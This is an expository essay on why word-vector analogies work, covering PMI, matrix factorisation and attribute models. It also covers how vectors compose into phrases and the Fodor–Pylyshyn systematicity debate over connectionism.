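Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, also measured accuracy by searching the whole vocabulary, including the input words. They built vectors directly from co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia and used straight-line distance instead of the cosine. When they used the logarithms of the counts, adjusted for word frequency, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off. It hardly fell when they erased the co-occurrences between the two words of each pair, such as king and queen. The regularity must therefore come largely from the other words that each word in a pair occurs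 with, for reasons the next section explains. However, their vocabulary had only 10,000 words, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from than the million-word vocabularies of 2013.

### Offsets and reasoning by analogy

An offset between word vectors is consistent when it is similar for many pairs of words that differ in the same property, such as being plural. That property then works like a microfeature spread over many units, and another layer can detect it with a dot product. The family-tree network had a unit for nationality that separated each English person from an Italian counterpart. In word2vec, a direction across all the units can separate words in a similar way, although much less cleanly.

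Word vectors can encode a relation even when they fail the analogy test for it. Rogers and colleagues cite 2016 work in which a method that learned from many examples of a relation recovered some answers that a single offset missed. Mikolov and colleagues had already found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Passing the test does not show that the network reasons by analogy. Skip-gram learns to predict nearby words, and it never subtracts one word's vector from another's. The experimenter chooses the three words, does the arithmetic and looks up the nearest neighbour. This procedure returns a word for any three inputs, whether or not they form a sensible analogy. In the examples that Mikolov and colleagues published, the pair Japan and sushi gives bratwurst for Germany, but it gives tapas, a Spanish food, for France.

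Rogers and colleagues distinguish the similarity of two relations from analogy as philosophers understand it. For example, someone using the philosophers' kind of analogy may note that Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, rotate and have at least one moon, and infer that Mars might support life because Earth does. The analogy test includes no such inference from known shared properties to a new one, and it does not assess whether the shared properties are relevant to the conclusion.

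Word vectors can pass the analogy test without representing who did what to whom. Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to whole sentences in language models. In an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), "the doctor will see the patient" minus "the doctor will help the student" plus "the lawyer will help the student" should give "the lawyer will see the patient". Representing each sentence as the sum of its word vectors would satisfy this equation exactly, but it would also give "the lawyer will see the patient" and "the patient will see the lawyer" the same vector.

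## Why word vectors add up, and what adding leaves out

Skip-gram is trained only to predict which words occur near each other, but the offset from its vector for "man" to its vector for "woman" is somewhat similar to the offset from "king" to "queen". The explanation starts with a statistic that computational linguists used long before word2vec.

### Pointwise mutual information

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word w and a neighbouring word c compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

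PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

P(w, c) is the probability that a pair of nearby words, picked at random from the text, is w with c. P(w) and P(c) are the probabilities of each word separately. PMI is zero when the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they occur together less often.

Suppose a text contains a million such pairs, with "king" as the centre word in 1,000 of them and "ruled" as the neighbour in 500. If the words were unrelated, we would expect them to occur together 0.5 times. If they occur together 20 times, that is 40 times as often as expected, and the PMI is log 40, or about 3.7.

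Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling is trying to reproduce this number. For each real pair, the program draws k random neighbours. With k = 5, "king" and "ruled" will turn up together about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times among the random pairs, compared with 20 times among the real ones. The model does best if it gives the pair a probability of 20/22.5 of being real. Since that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the dot product of the two vectors, e^x must be 20/2.5 = 8, and x must be about 2.1. In general, the best dot product is:

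u_c · v_w = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example, this is 3.7 − 1.6 = 2.1. (The derivation assumes that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency. Raising the frequencies to the power of 3/4, as word2vec does, changes the formula slightly.)

These values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Finding two sets of vectors whose dot products reproduce the table amounts to factorising a matrix, because the table is then the product of two smaller ones. Skip-gram does this implicitly, without constructing the large table.

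*InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that the proof of an exact match assumes the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. With so few, skip-gram can only approximate the match, and it fits frequent pairs more closely because errors on them add more to the loss. When k was 5, the training objective was 39% away from its theoretical best with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000.

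Levy and Goldberg also made word vectors directly from the PMI table, replacing negative values with zero, and tested them on analogies using a formula that multiplies similarities. These vectors answered 65.5% of the questions in Google's test, compared with 61.9% for the best skip-gram vectors. On Microsoft's questions about word forms, skip-gram scored 62.7% and the PMI vectors 46.6%. Levy and Goldberg suspected that skip-gram's emphasis on frequent pairs helped there, since words such as "the" and "many" reveal a lot about grammatical form. But much of what the analogy test measures is already in the word counts before a network is trained on them.

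### From ratios to offsets

PMI can also be written as log [P(c | w) / P(c)], where P(c | w) is the probability of finding c near w. Subtracting the PMI of "queen" and c from the PMI of "king" and c therefore leaves the logarithm of a ratio:

log [P(c | king) / P(c | queen)]

If this ratio is the same for "man" and "woman" for every word c, then the row for "king" differs from the row for "queen" exactly as the row for "man" differs from the row for "woman", so the analogy holds exactly for the rows of the table. Several explanations of word analogies start from this condition, but they still need a reason why the ratios should match in ordinary text.

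### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues proposed a model that represents a word's meaning as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal. The ratios match in this model because each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, an attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s if they agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

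Take two attributes, royal with a strength of 0.6 and female with a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on the first and differ on the second, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as unrelated words would. "King" and "woman" differ on both, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so every PMI is a contribution from royal plus a contribution from female:

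| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.652 | 0.247 | −1 × 0.734 | −1.139 |
| queen | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 |
| man | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 |
| woman | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 |

Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" and adding the row for "woman" gives (0.247, 0.652, −1.139, −0.734), which is the row for "queen". "King" and "man" have the same contribution from female, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves the effect of being royal. Adding that effect to "woman" produces "queen".

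The same holds for any number of attributes, regardless of their strengths, even if one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. With d attributes, d + 1 dimensions are enough to reproduce the whole PMI table.

### Why the logarithm matters

Vectors made from the ratios themselves, without the logarithm, do worse. To see why, let r be 1 for a royal word and −1 for any other, and let f be 1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. For two words with values r, f and r′, f′, the ratio is:

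(1 + 0.6rr′)(1 + 0.2ff′) = 1 + 0.6rr′ + 0.2ff′ + 0.12rr′ff′

The last term adds a dimension that depends on the product of r and f. Scaled to a size of 1 for a single word, its value is 1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". On this dimension, king − man + woman is therefore −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, whereas "queen" is 1. With these strengths, the error is large enough to make "king" the nearest word to the result.

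Dropping the smallest dimension would fix this example, but not a realistic vocabulary. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has a strength of 0.72, which is greater than that of the third attribute. A vector that keeps the largest dimensions will include the unwanted product before the weak attribute. Korchinski and colleagues found that the dimensions of the Wikipedia table also vary widely in strength, and that taking logarithms improved accuracy on real analogies, as the model predicts.

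### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

Real co-occurrence counts are noisy, and no language has a word for every combination of attributes. Neither problem matters much in the model, because an attribute affects the whole table in a coordinated way while random errors largely cancel out. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words. An attribute's contribution grows in proportion to that number, while the contribution of noise grows only in proportion to its square root. For eight attributes, the number of possible words is 256 and its square root is 16.

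In simulations, analogies remained highly accurate even when the random errors in the logarithms had a standard deviation of about 1. Accuracy fell only when the vectors had enough dimensions to start fitting the noise. In another simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed about 98% of the table's entries. The analogies still held, with some noise added.

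This also explains why erasing pairs such as king and queen from the Wikipedia counts made so little difference. In a model with eight attributes, each word has one partner that differs from it only in gender, so erasing those pairs changes one of the 256 entries in each row. The other entries still show that "king" tends to occur near male words and "queen" near female ones.

The model reproduces the general pattern of the Wikipedia results, but this does not show that real attributes act independently. Offsets for the same relation match exactly in the model but only loosely in word2vec. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

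### The random-walk explanation

In an earlier, geometric explanation from 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues gave each word a position in a hidden space and treated writing as a random walk through that space, so that words with nearby positions tend to occur together. If the positions are spread evenly in every direction, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their PMI, and the ratios match closely enough for analogies to work.

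Korchinski and colleagues object that an even spread would make all the dimensions equally strong, which is not what they found in Wikipedia. They also argue that the strongest dimensions of real tables correspond to meanings that figure in analogies, which would be surprising if the hidden space had no particular connection with them. Their own model explains the correspondence because its dimensions are the attributes, but it relies on the assumption of independence. According to *InfiniteWalk*, work by Allen and colleagues explains the analogies from the geometry of the PMI table without the strong assumptions that generative models need.

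### Features and constituents

A queen is both royal and female, and neither feature comes first. A sum suits these features well because the order of addition doesn't matter.

A phrase is made of constituents, which are words or shorter phrases in particular positions. "Dogs chase cats" does not describe something that is both a dog and a cat. A constituent can also occur twice, as in "dogs chase dogs", but a feature such as "female" cannot apply to the same thing twice. The 1986 chapter used a similar distinction to argue that the pattern for a car should not contain the pattern for a wheel in the way that the pattern for a chimpanzee contains the pattern for an ape. Showing that "queen" decomposes into features therefore does not show that a network can compose a phrase from its constituents.

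The two are easy to confuse because researchers can test both by adding vectors and checking the result. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied 2,458 sentences labelled with the kinds of information they contain. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema has the labels location, theatre name and genre. The sentence vectors of two models correlated much better with the correct labels than with shuffled ones. Guo and colleagues also estimated a vector for each label and added these vectors to predict the average vector for a held-out combination of labels.

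They correctly describe this as a test of additive compositionality, but the labels are features of the whole sentence. Any scheme that records only what a sentence mentions would give the same labels to "the dog that bit the man" and "the man that bit the dog".

### Adding and multiplying word vectors

Researchers had begun to compare ways of composing phrases before word2vec existed. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, illustrate the main options with the phrase "practical difficulty". Each word has a made-up vector that counts its occurrences near five other words, such as "music" and "solution":

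- practical: (0, 6, 2, 10, 4)
- difficulty: (1, 8, 4, 4, 0)
- sum: (1, 14, 6, 14, 4)
- elementwise product: (0, 48, 8, 40, 0)

The sum keeps every context in which either word occurs. The elementwise product multiplies the numbers in matching positions, so it keeps only the contexts that the two words share. Mitchell and Lapata thought this might capture how one word picks out the relevant part of another's meaning. For example, "brown cow" refers to a particular kind of cow rather than a blend of brown and cow.

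They asked 204 people to rate the similarity of pairs of phrases, such as "vast amount" and "large quantity", on a scale from 1 to 7. They then measured how well the ratings correlated with the similarity of the composed vectors:

| Method | Adjective and noun | Noun and noun | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Elementwise product | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
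| Main word alone | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Whole phrase counted as one word | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Agreement between people | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The product did best among these methods, and for pairs of nouns it agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. The results for adjectives are less impressive than they look, because ignoring the adjective gave a correlation of 0.43, higher than for the plain sum.

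The best method also depended on the vectors. When Mitchell and Lapata represented words by the topics they tend to appear in, most components were close to zero, and multiplying them destroyed useful information. For adjectives and nouns, the product's correlation fell to 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the sum. In the first experiment, each component was the ratio P(c | w)/P(c), whose logarithm is the PMI. Multiplying two such ratios is equivalent to adding two PMIs, so the product, which did best in that experiment, is closely related to adding vectors like those skip-gram learns.

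### The same words in a different order

Adding word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. Better word vectors would not help, because both sums add the same three vectors. Five different words can be arranged in 120 orders, all with the same sum. Elementwise multiplication also ignores word order.

Mitchell and Lapata cite two sentences that Thomas Landauer and colleagues devised in 1997. Both use exactly the same words, but in one an office worker has a drinking problem, and in the other an office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle. Adding the word vectors therefore gives the same sum for both. That sum can still be useful for finding documents on a topic, since both sentences are about offices and drink, but you can't tell from it who hit whom.

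Weighting each word by its position gives the two chasing sentences different vectors. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, "cats" contributes more than "dogs" to the vector for "cats chase dogs", and less to the vector for "dogs chase cats". But a larger contribution from "cats" could equally mean that a text is mainly about cats. A single number for each position records a word's role poorly, and later methods instead transform each word's vector according to its role before adding.

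Mitchell and Lapata saw a more general weakness, which was that none of the representations they tested had internal structure. A program therefore could not break a composed vector into parts and interpret or operate on each one separately.

### Adjectives as matrices

Even when word order doesn't matter, addition is too rigid for adjectives because it moves every noun's vector by the same amount in the same direction. A red watermelon is red on the inside, a red Ferrari is red on the outside, and a fake gun is not a gun. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, borrowed a solution from formal semantics, which treats an adjective as a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of the phrase.

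In their version, the function is a matrix, a grid of weights that turns one vector into another, as a layer of linear units does. Suppose the four components of a vector stand for concrete, abstract, colour and politics. "Chair" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "initiative" is (0, 1, 0, 0). A matrix for "green" could keep the first two components, copy the first into the third, and copy the second into the fourth. A green chair is then (1, 0, 1, 0), and a green initiative is (0, 1, 0, 1). Adding a fixed vector for "green" would instead give both nouns the same amounts of colour and politics.

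Baroni and Zamparelli learned the matrices from a collection of 2.83 billion words. They first counted the contexts of whole phrases, such as "green chair", as if each phrase were one word, and compressed all the vectors to 300 dimensions. For each of 36 adjectives, they then used regression to find the matrix that best turned noun vectors into phrase vectors. They predicted each of 26,440 phrases from a matrix fitted without it, and ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their similarity to the prediction. The median rank of the correct phrase was:

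- 170 for a matrix per adjective
- 257 for the sum of the adjective and noun vectors
- 448 for the noun vector alone
- 1,000 or worse for the elementwise product, and for a single set of weights shared by all adjectives

The matrices did best, but the correct phrase was still outside the top 1,000 for 27% of the phrases. Some of these failures may come from the target vectors, since counts for rare phrases are unreliable. For "historical thing", the predicted vector's nearest neighbour was "historical reality", while the observed vector's was "different today".

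The poor result for multiplication seems to contradict Mitchell and Lapata's findings. Baroni and Zamparelli suggest that addition may have done better in their tests because they first scaled all the vectors to the same length. Multiplication also works badly on compressed vectors, whose components can be negative, so they had to test it on the uncompressed counts.

Representing adjectives as matrices and nouns as vectors distinguishes the two, and a phrase can use several matrices in turn, as in "large black dog". But each adjective needs 90,000 weights and hundreds of example phrases, and the matrix for "green" in "green chair" does not apply to "the chair is green". A verb such as "chase" takes two nouns, so a function that multiplies every component of one noun's vector by every component of the other's would need 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million, weights for that verb. The method becomes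 sensitive to structure by learning a separate function for each adjective or verb, and what it learns about "chase" may not carry over to "follow".

### Phrase vectors from transformers

Simple addition predicts transformers' vectors for short phrases surprisingly well, given that transformers can combine words in far more complicated ways. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, along with the older language model BERT. They tried to predict the vectors for 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore" and "toothache", from the vectors for each compound's two parts.

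They compared the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors with the cosines between random pairs of compounds. Their measure of separation is 0 if the two sets of cosines have the same distribution and approaches 1 as they stop overlapping:

| Model | Cosine, sum | Separation, sum | Cosine, regression | Separation, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
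| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

For the three newer models, the sum was nearly as good as a regression with fitted weights, and a small neural network did no better than the regression. Elementwise multiplication failed, with cosines around zero or below. The random pairs are needed to interpret BERT's result. BERT has the highest cosine for the sum, but its low separation means that unrelated compounds also have very similar vectors.

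Addition worked just as well for 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training data. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because a trained model may have learned a general way of combining words and applied it to new ones. Testing the role of architecture would require a comparison with untrained models. A model that averaged the pieces of each compound would also do well on the invented compounds.

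The Google and Mistral vectors for phrases such as "red ball" were almost as close to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" as to the vector for "red-colored ball". Addition suits such phrases because both words describe the same object, much as "royal" and "female" both describe a queen. It can work less well for compounds. Adding "boat" and "house" gives the same result for "boathouse" and "houseboat", although the first is a building and the second is a boat. Such pairs have little effect on an average over thousands of compounds. Guo and colleagues give other cases where addition should fail, including "hot dog", "give up" and sarcastic remarks.

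The vectors for the parts of a phrase also change when a transformer processes the parts together. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) examined words that models split into two tokens. The sum of the two tokens' vectors matched the structure of the whole-word vectors better when the model had processed the tokens together than when it had processed them separately. This held for every model family compared, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

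When word vectors are added, each may already contain information about the others. Many sentence embeddings are averages of such vectors. When a transformer reads "cats chase dogs", attention can add information about "cats" and "chase" to the vector for "dogs". In "dogs chase cats", no words precede "dogs". The two averages can therefore differ, even though averaging itself ignores order.

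## The systematicity argument against connectionism

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that any human mind able to represent "cats chase dogs" can also represent "dogs chase cats". They were arguing against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of the sort described in the PDP volumes. A transformer may represent both thoughts by giving them different vectors, but an engineer could also build a network that can represent only one of them.

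Their argument has four premises:

1. Human thought is productive, systematic and inferentially coherent (terms explained below).
2. This is a law of psychology and not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Mental representations that contain other representations as parts, together with processes that respond to those parts, would explain it.
4. Networks whose units merely excite and inhibit one another do not explain it.

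Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent things. It might still run on one, as a program runs on electronic circuits.

### Symbols that contain other symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that states inside the head represent the world, but disagreed about how those states relate to one another. To show the difference, they compared two simple machines that infer A from A&B ("A and B"). The first is a network with a node for A&B and a node for A, where a node may be a single unit or a pattern over many units. Activating the A&B node activates the A node. The second machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P there.

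On the tape, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", so the machine cannot write the whole without writing the part. This makes "A" a classical constituent, a part that is present whenever the whole structure is present. In the network, the A&B node can be active while the A node is off. The label "A&B" has parts, but the labels are only for human readers. Swapping them would not change what the network does, whereas swapping the symbols on the tape would change what the machine does.

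A classical theory, in their sense, holds that mental representations have such constituents and that mental processes respond to them. A single rule for expressions of the form P&Q then works on "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" as well as on "A&B". They took this literally, requiring that the constituents and their arrangement correspond to physical properties of the brain and that those properties cause behaviour. But they did not require the parts of a symbol to lie side by side, since an ordinary computer scatters them through its memory. Nor did they require the mind to store its rules explicitly or to work one step at a time.

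### Productivity

Thought is productive if a person can, in principle, think indefinitely many different thoughts. A finite brain cannot store each of them separately, but it can build them from a finite stock of parts if some structures can contain others of the same kind. English sentences can contain clauses within clauses, so a speaker can always add another to "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat."

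In the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes, Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that the ability to process clauses within clauses was essential to human thought, noting that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, whereas other sentences with clauses within clauses are easy. People also do better on the hard sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they have the relevant knowledge and lack only the resources to use it. A symbol machine keeps knowledge and resources separate, because a longer tape gives it more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes.

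However, nobody has ever understood an unlimited number of sentences, so productivity is an idealisation that a connectionist can reject. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore set it aside and based their argument on systematicity, which concerns only thoughts that people actually have.

### Systematicity and inference

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that no native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl without also being able to say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary resembles a phrase book in this respect, since someone can know the word "cat" and not know "deciduous conifer". This systematicity is therefore a property of how people combine words.

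Grammar explains why language is systematic. Suppose an English sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb such as "loves" and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who has mastered the grammar can use all four. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the systematicity of thought in the same way. They held that the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John have mental representations with the same parts.

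The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from one thought to another. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help someone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", because neither word has its usual meaning there. Smolensky had suggested that a network's representation of coffee would vary with the context, so that coffee in a can and coffee with a man would have only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the example that turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stands for a slightly different relation each time, it is unclear why the conclusion follows, even if each relation is transitive (if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C). "Furrier than" is transitive too, but turtles being slower than rabbits and rabbits being furrier than Ferraris does not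 make turtles slower than Ferraris.

Fodor and Pylyshyn used "inferential coherence" to mean that people who can make one inference can generally make others of the same logical form. For example, someone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence naming four people, will also infer it from one naming three. A symbol system can use one rule for all these cases. A network with a separate node for each premise could draw the conclusion from premises with an odd number of names but not from those with an even number.

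### How systematic people and animals are

Fodor and Pylyshyn presented these regularities as obvious facts and cited few experiments. Some are less obvious than others. For example, English speakers say "gave the library a book" but not "donated the library a book", although the verbs have similar meanings. A classical theory can accommodate this by assigning the verbs to different grammatical classes, but it then needs to explain why speakers have those classes. Fodor and Pylyshyn were unsure exactly how systematic natural languages are.

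Logical inference is a harder case for the classical view. Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994), in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, considered modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". They argued that people's deductive abilities do not cluster as a classical architecture predicts, so systematicity here counts against the classical view. A defender can reply that people have the general ability but limited memory or attention keeps them from using it. That is reasonable, but if classicists may blame every gap in ability on limited resources, no observed gap could count against systematicity, and the claim that minds have no such gaps tells us less.

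Fodor and Pylyshyn also extended the claim to animals without language. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They allowed exceptions for signals with a special biological role, such as the shape of a predator. In *Bee-ing There*, Tetzlaff reviewed research on honeybee navigation and argued that many of the bees' abilities to acquire navigational information are systematic. Tetzlaff took this as a reason to think that bees have a kind of language of thought. If these abilities are systematic, systematicity does not depend on learning to speak. But bees could be systematic about locations and flights without being systematic about everything they can represent.

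One can also treat systematicity as part of what it means to have a concept. The philosopher Gareth Evans had proposed such a principle, called the generality constraint. On this view, we would not credit someone with the thought that John loves Mary if they could not make sense of Mary loving John. Any creature that has concepts would then be systematic by definition. This reply changes the question, but scientists would still have to explain how a brain meets the definition.

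### A list of four sentences

Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word "punctate" for a mind whose abilities are unrelated, such as one that can think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They held that no such mind exists and that this is no accident. In their view, connectionism treats a mind's representations as a list, and "any collection of items is a possible list".

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b are names and R is a relation. The easiest way to store this language is probably to list the four sentences as unanalysed wholes. A mind that did so would behave perfectly systematically. But if every mind in a population had all four sentences, the list would not explain why, because a mind could just as well store a list with some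 of them missing. A grammar with two names and one relation would explain it, because it generates exactly those four sentences.

The gap widens quickly as the language grows. With ten names and one relation, there are 100 possible sentences and 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of them. Only about one list in 35 trillion contains the reverse of every sentence on it, so if minds were lists put together at random, very few would be systematic.

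Training shapes a network's representations, so a network trained on the speech of systematic people might well become systematic. But the explanation would then depend partly on the speakers, whose own systematicity would still need explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a connectionist who adopts a policy of never building a network with a node for aRb unless it also has one for bRa. They objected that this policy describes the regularity without explaining how nature produces it. They wanted a mechanism, and the only one they knew of was a system of symbols with constituents.

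Being systematic is therefore different from explaining systematicity, and later tests of trained networks mostly measure whether the networks are systematic. The thought experiment also raises a problem for classicists. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that the minds in their example might store the language as a list, and say that we would still need a symbolic analysis to see the pattern. But if the list has no constituents, constituents cannot cause it to be complete. The symbolic analysis would then describe the pattern well, but the pattern would have some other cause, perhaps how the minds learned or evolved. This is much weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that constituents are physically present and cause systematicity.

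### Why microfeatures are not constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that having many parts does not give distributed representations the structure the systematicity argument requires. One of their reasons was that constituents must have meanings of their own. If a pattern represents John but its individual units represent nothing, the units are not constituents.

The second reason applies when each unit stands for a microfeature, as when a network represents a cup by a pattern that includes a unit for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that feature-based theories of concepts had well-known inadequacies, which microfeatures did nothing to address. But even a correct theory of this kind would not supply constituents. They compared the relation between a concept and its microfeatures to the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried". Being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means, but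 the word "unmarried" is not part of the word "bachelor" in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". A system can have microfeatures with or without constituents, so showing that it has microfeatures does not show whether it has constituents. Hinton and colleagues had made a similar distinction between an object's type and its parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered features that combine a filler with a role. The thought that John loves Mary would be the set {+JOHN-SUBJECT, +LOVES, +MARY-OBJECT}, where each label names one feature. They cited the 1986 chapter and Hinton's later work on part-whole hierarchies as apparent examples of this proposal, and raised several objections to it.

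Subsets of features do not match constituents. For example, the set above has {+JOHN-SUBJECT, +MARY-OBJECT} as a subset, but "John … Mary" is not a phrase in the sentence.

Representing two thoughts at once brings back the binding problem. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the combined set of features contains John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, and both loving and hating. The same set fits three other pairs of thoughts, including John loving Sally while Bill hates Mary. A separate feature for each combination of subject, verb and object would remove this ambiguity, but the network would need far too many. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, it would need 100 million such features, compared with 2,000 for names as subjects or objects and 100 for verbs. Even features for whole combinations could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates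 Sally because John loves Mary".

The objection most relevant to systematicity is that if +JOHN-SUBJECT and +JOHN-OBJECT are basic features with no internal structure, the name John appears only in their labels, and the features themselves have no more in common than either has with +HAS-A-HANDLE. A network could have one John feature and lack the other, so the theory doesn't explain why anyone who can think of John as loving can also think of him as loved. Hinton's family-tree network had this weakness, since it used unrelated units for Colin as the person asked about and Colin as an answer.

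The objection is less convincing against the 1986 chapter's general proposal. In that proposal, the network forms the pattern for John as lover by combining a pattern for John with a pattern for the role. If it combines every filler with every role in the same way, then anything that can be a lover can also be loved, and the two role-specific patterns for John are related because the network builds both from the same pattern. Reduced descriptions could also keep two propositions distinct by compressing each into a compact pattern before combining them. But the proposal was only a sketch, and Fodor and Pylyshyn read its combined patterns as unstructured labels, which a finished version might have avoided.

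### Symbol systems with gaps

The argument so far assumes that symbols with constituents guarantee systematicity, which the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa denied. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his examples, a symbol machine with the words "John", "Mary", "Jane", "loves", "hates" and "fears". Its program allows it to write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these sentences in reverse. Each sentence has constituents, and its meaning depends on their meanings and arrangement. Yet the machine can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John.

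Letting sentences contain other sentences does not guarantee systematicity. If a machine can put "not" in front of any sentence, it can represent the denial of any sentence it can represent, and the denial of that denial, but it may still be unable to swap the names in the sentence.

In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), Aizawa compared the argument with explanations from the history of science, and concluded that connectionism does not explain systematicity but also that the argument sets a very high standard for explanation. Eponon and colleagues describe a comparison with astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth, and astronomers had to add the assumption that these centres stay in line with the Sun, which the basic theory did not require. In Copernicus's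 system, Mercury and Venus orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they always appear near it. For Aizawa, a network made systematic by an added condition is like Ptolemy's system. But a symbol system also needs an added condition, namely that its program allows every name in every position.

This standard may be too strict, since even the Copernican explanation depends on the further fact that the orbits of Mercury and Venus are smaller than the Earth's. Astronomers had independent evidence for that fact. A fairer standard would require independent evidence of whatever condition makes a mind systematic, and neither side had much in 1988.

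Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the classical view by saying that symbol systems are systematic "by default". Suppose a system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c). The simplest rule allows any three names to fill the three places. A designer could stop the system from representing Bill as the introducer, but only by sorting the names into classes and writing a longer rule that mentions those classes. In a network, by contrast, the designer has to do extra work to get systematicity.

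This is a plausible reply, but it gives up some of the original claim. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that, on classical assumptions, the link between related thoughts "couldn't but hold". The default version is only the claim that simpler symbol systems are systematic, so it also needs the premise that minds tend to be simple in the relevant way. Simplicity also depends on the size of the language. Goodale and Mascarenhas themselves think a list is probably the most efficient way to store four sentences, but with ten names and 100 sentences, a grammar is much shorter than a list.

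Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Phillips and Wilson, dissatisfied with the default reply, used category theory in 2014 to specify which symbolic theories must be systematic. Category theory, a branch of mathematics, characterises a construction by its relations to others. For example, the product of a set of lovers and a set of people loved must contain exactly one item for every way of choosing one member from each set. If both sets contain John and Mary, a collection that includes (John, Mary) but omits (Mary, John) is not a product. A theory on which the mind forms its thoughts as products would therefore rule out Aizawa's machine. This leaves open why minds should form products rather than smaller collections of pairs, but the requirement is precise and general, with no reference to any particular thought.

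### The dilemma and the possible replies

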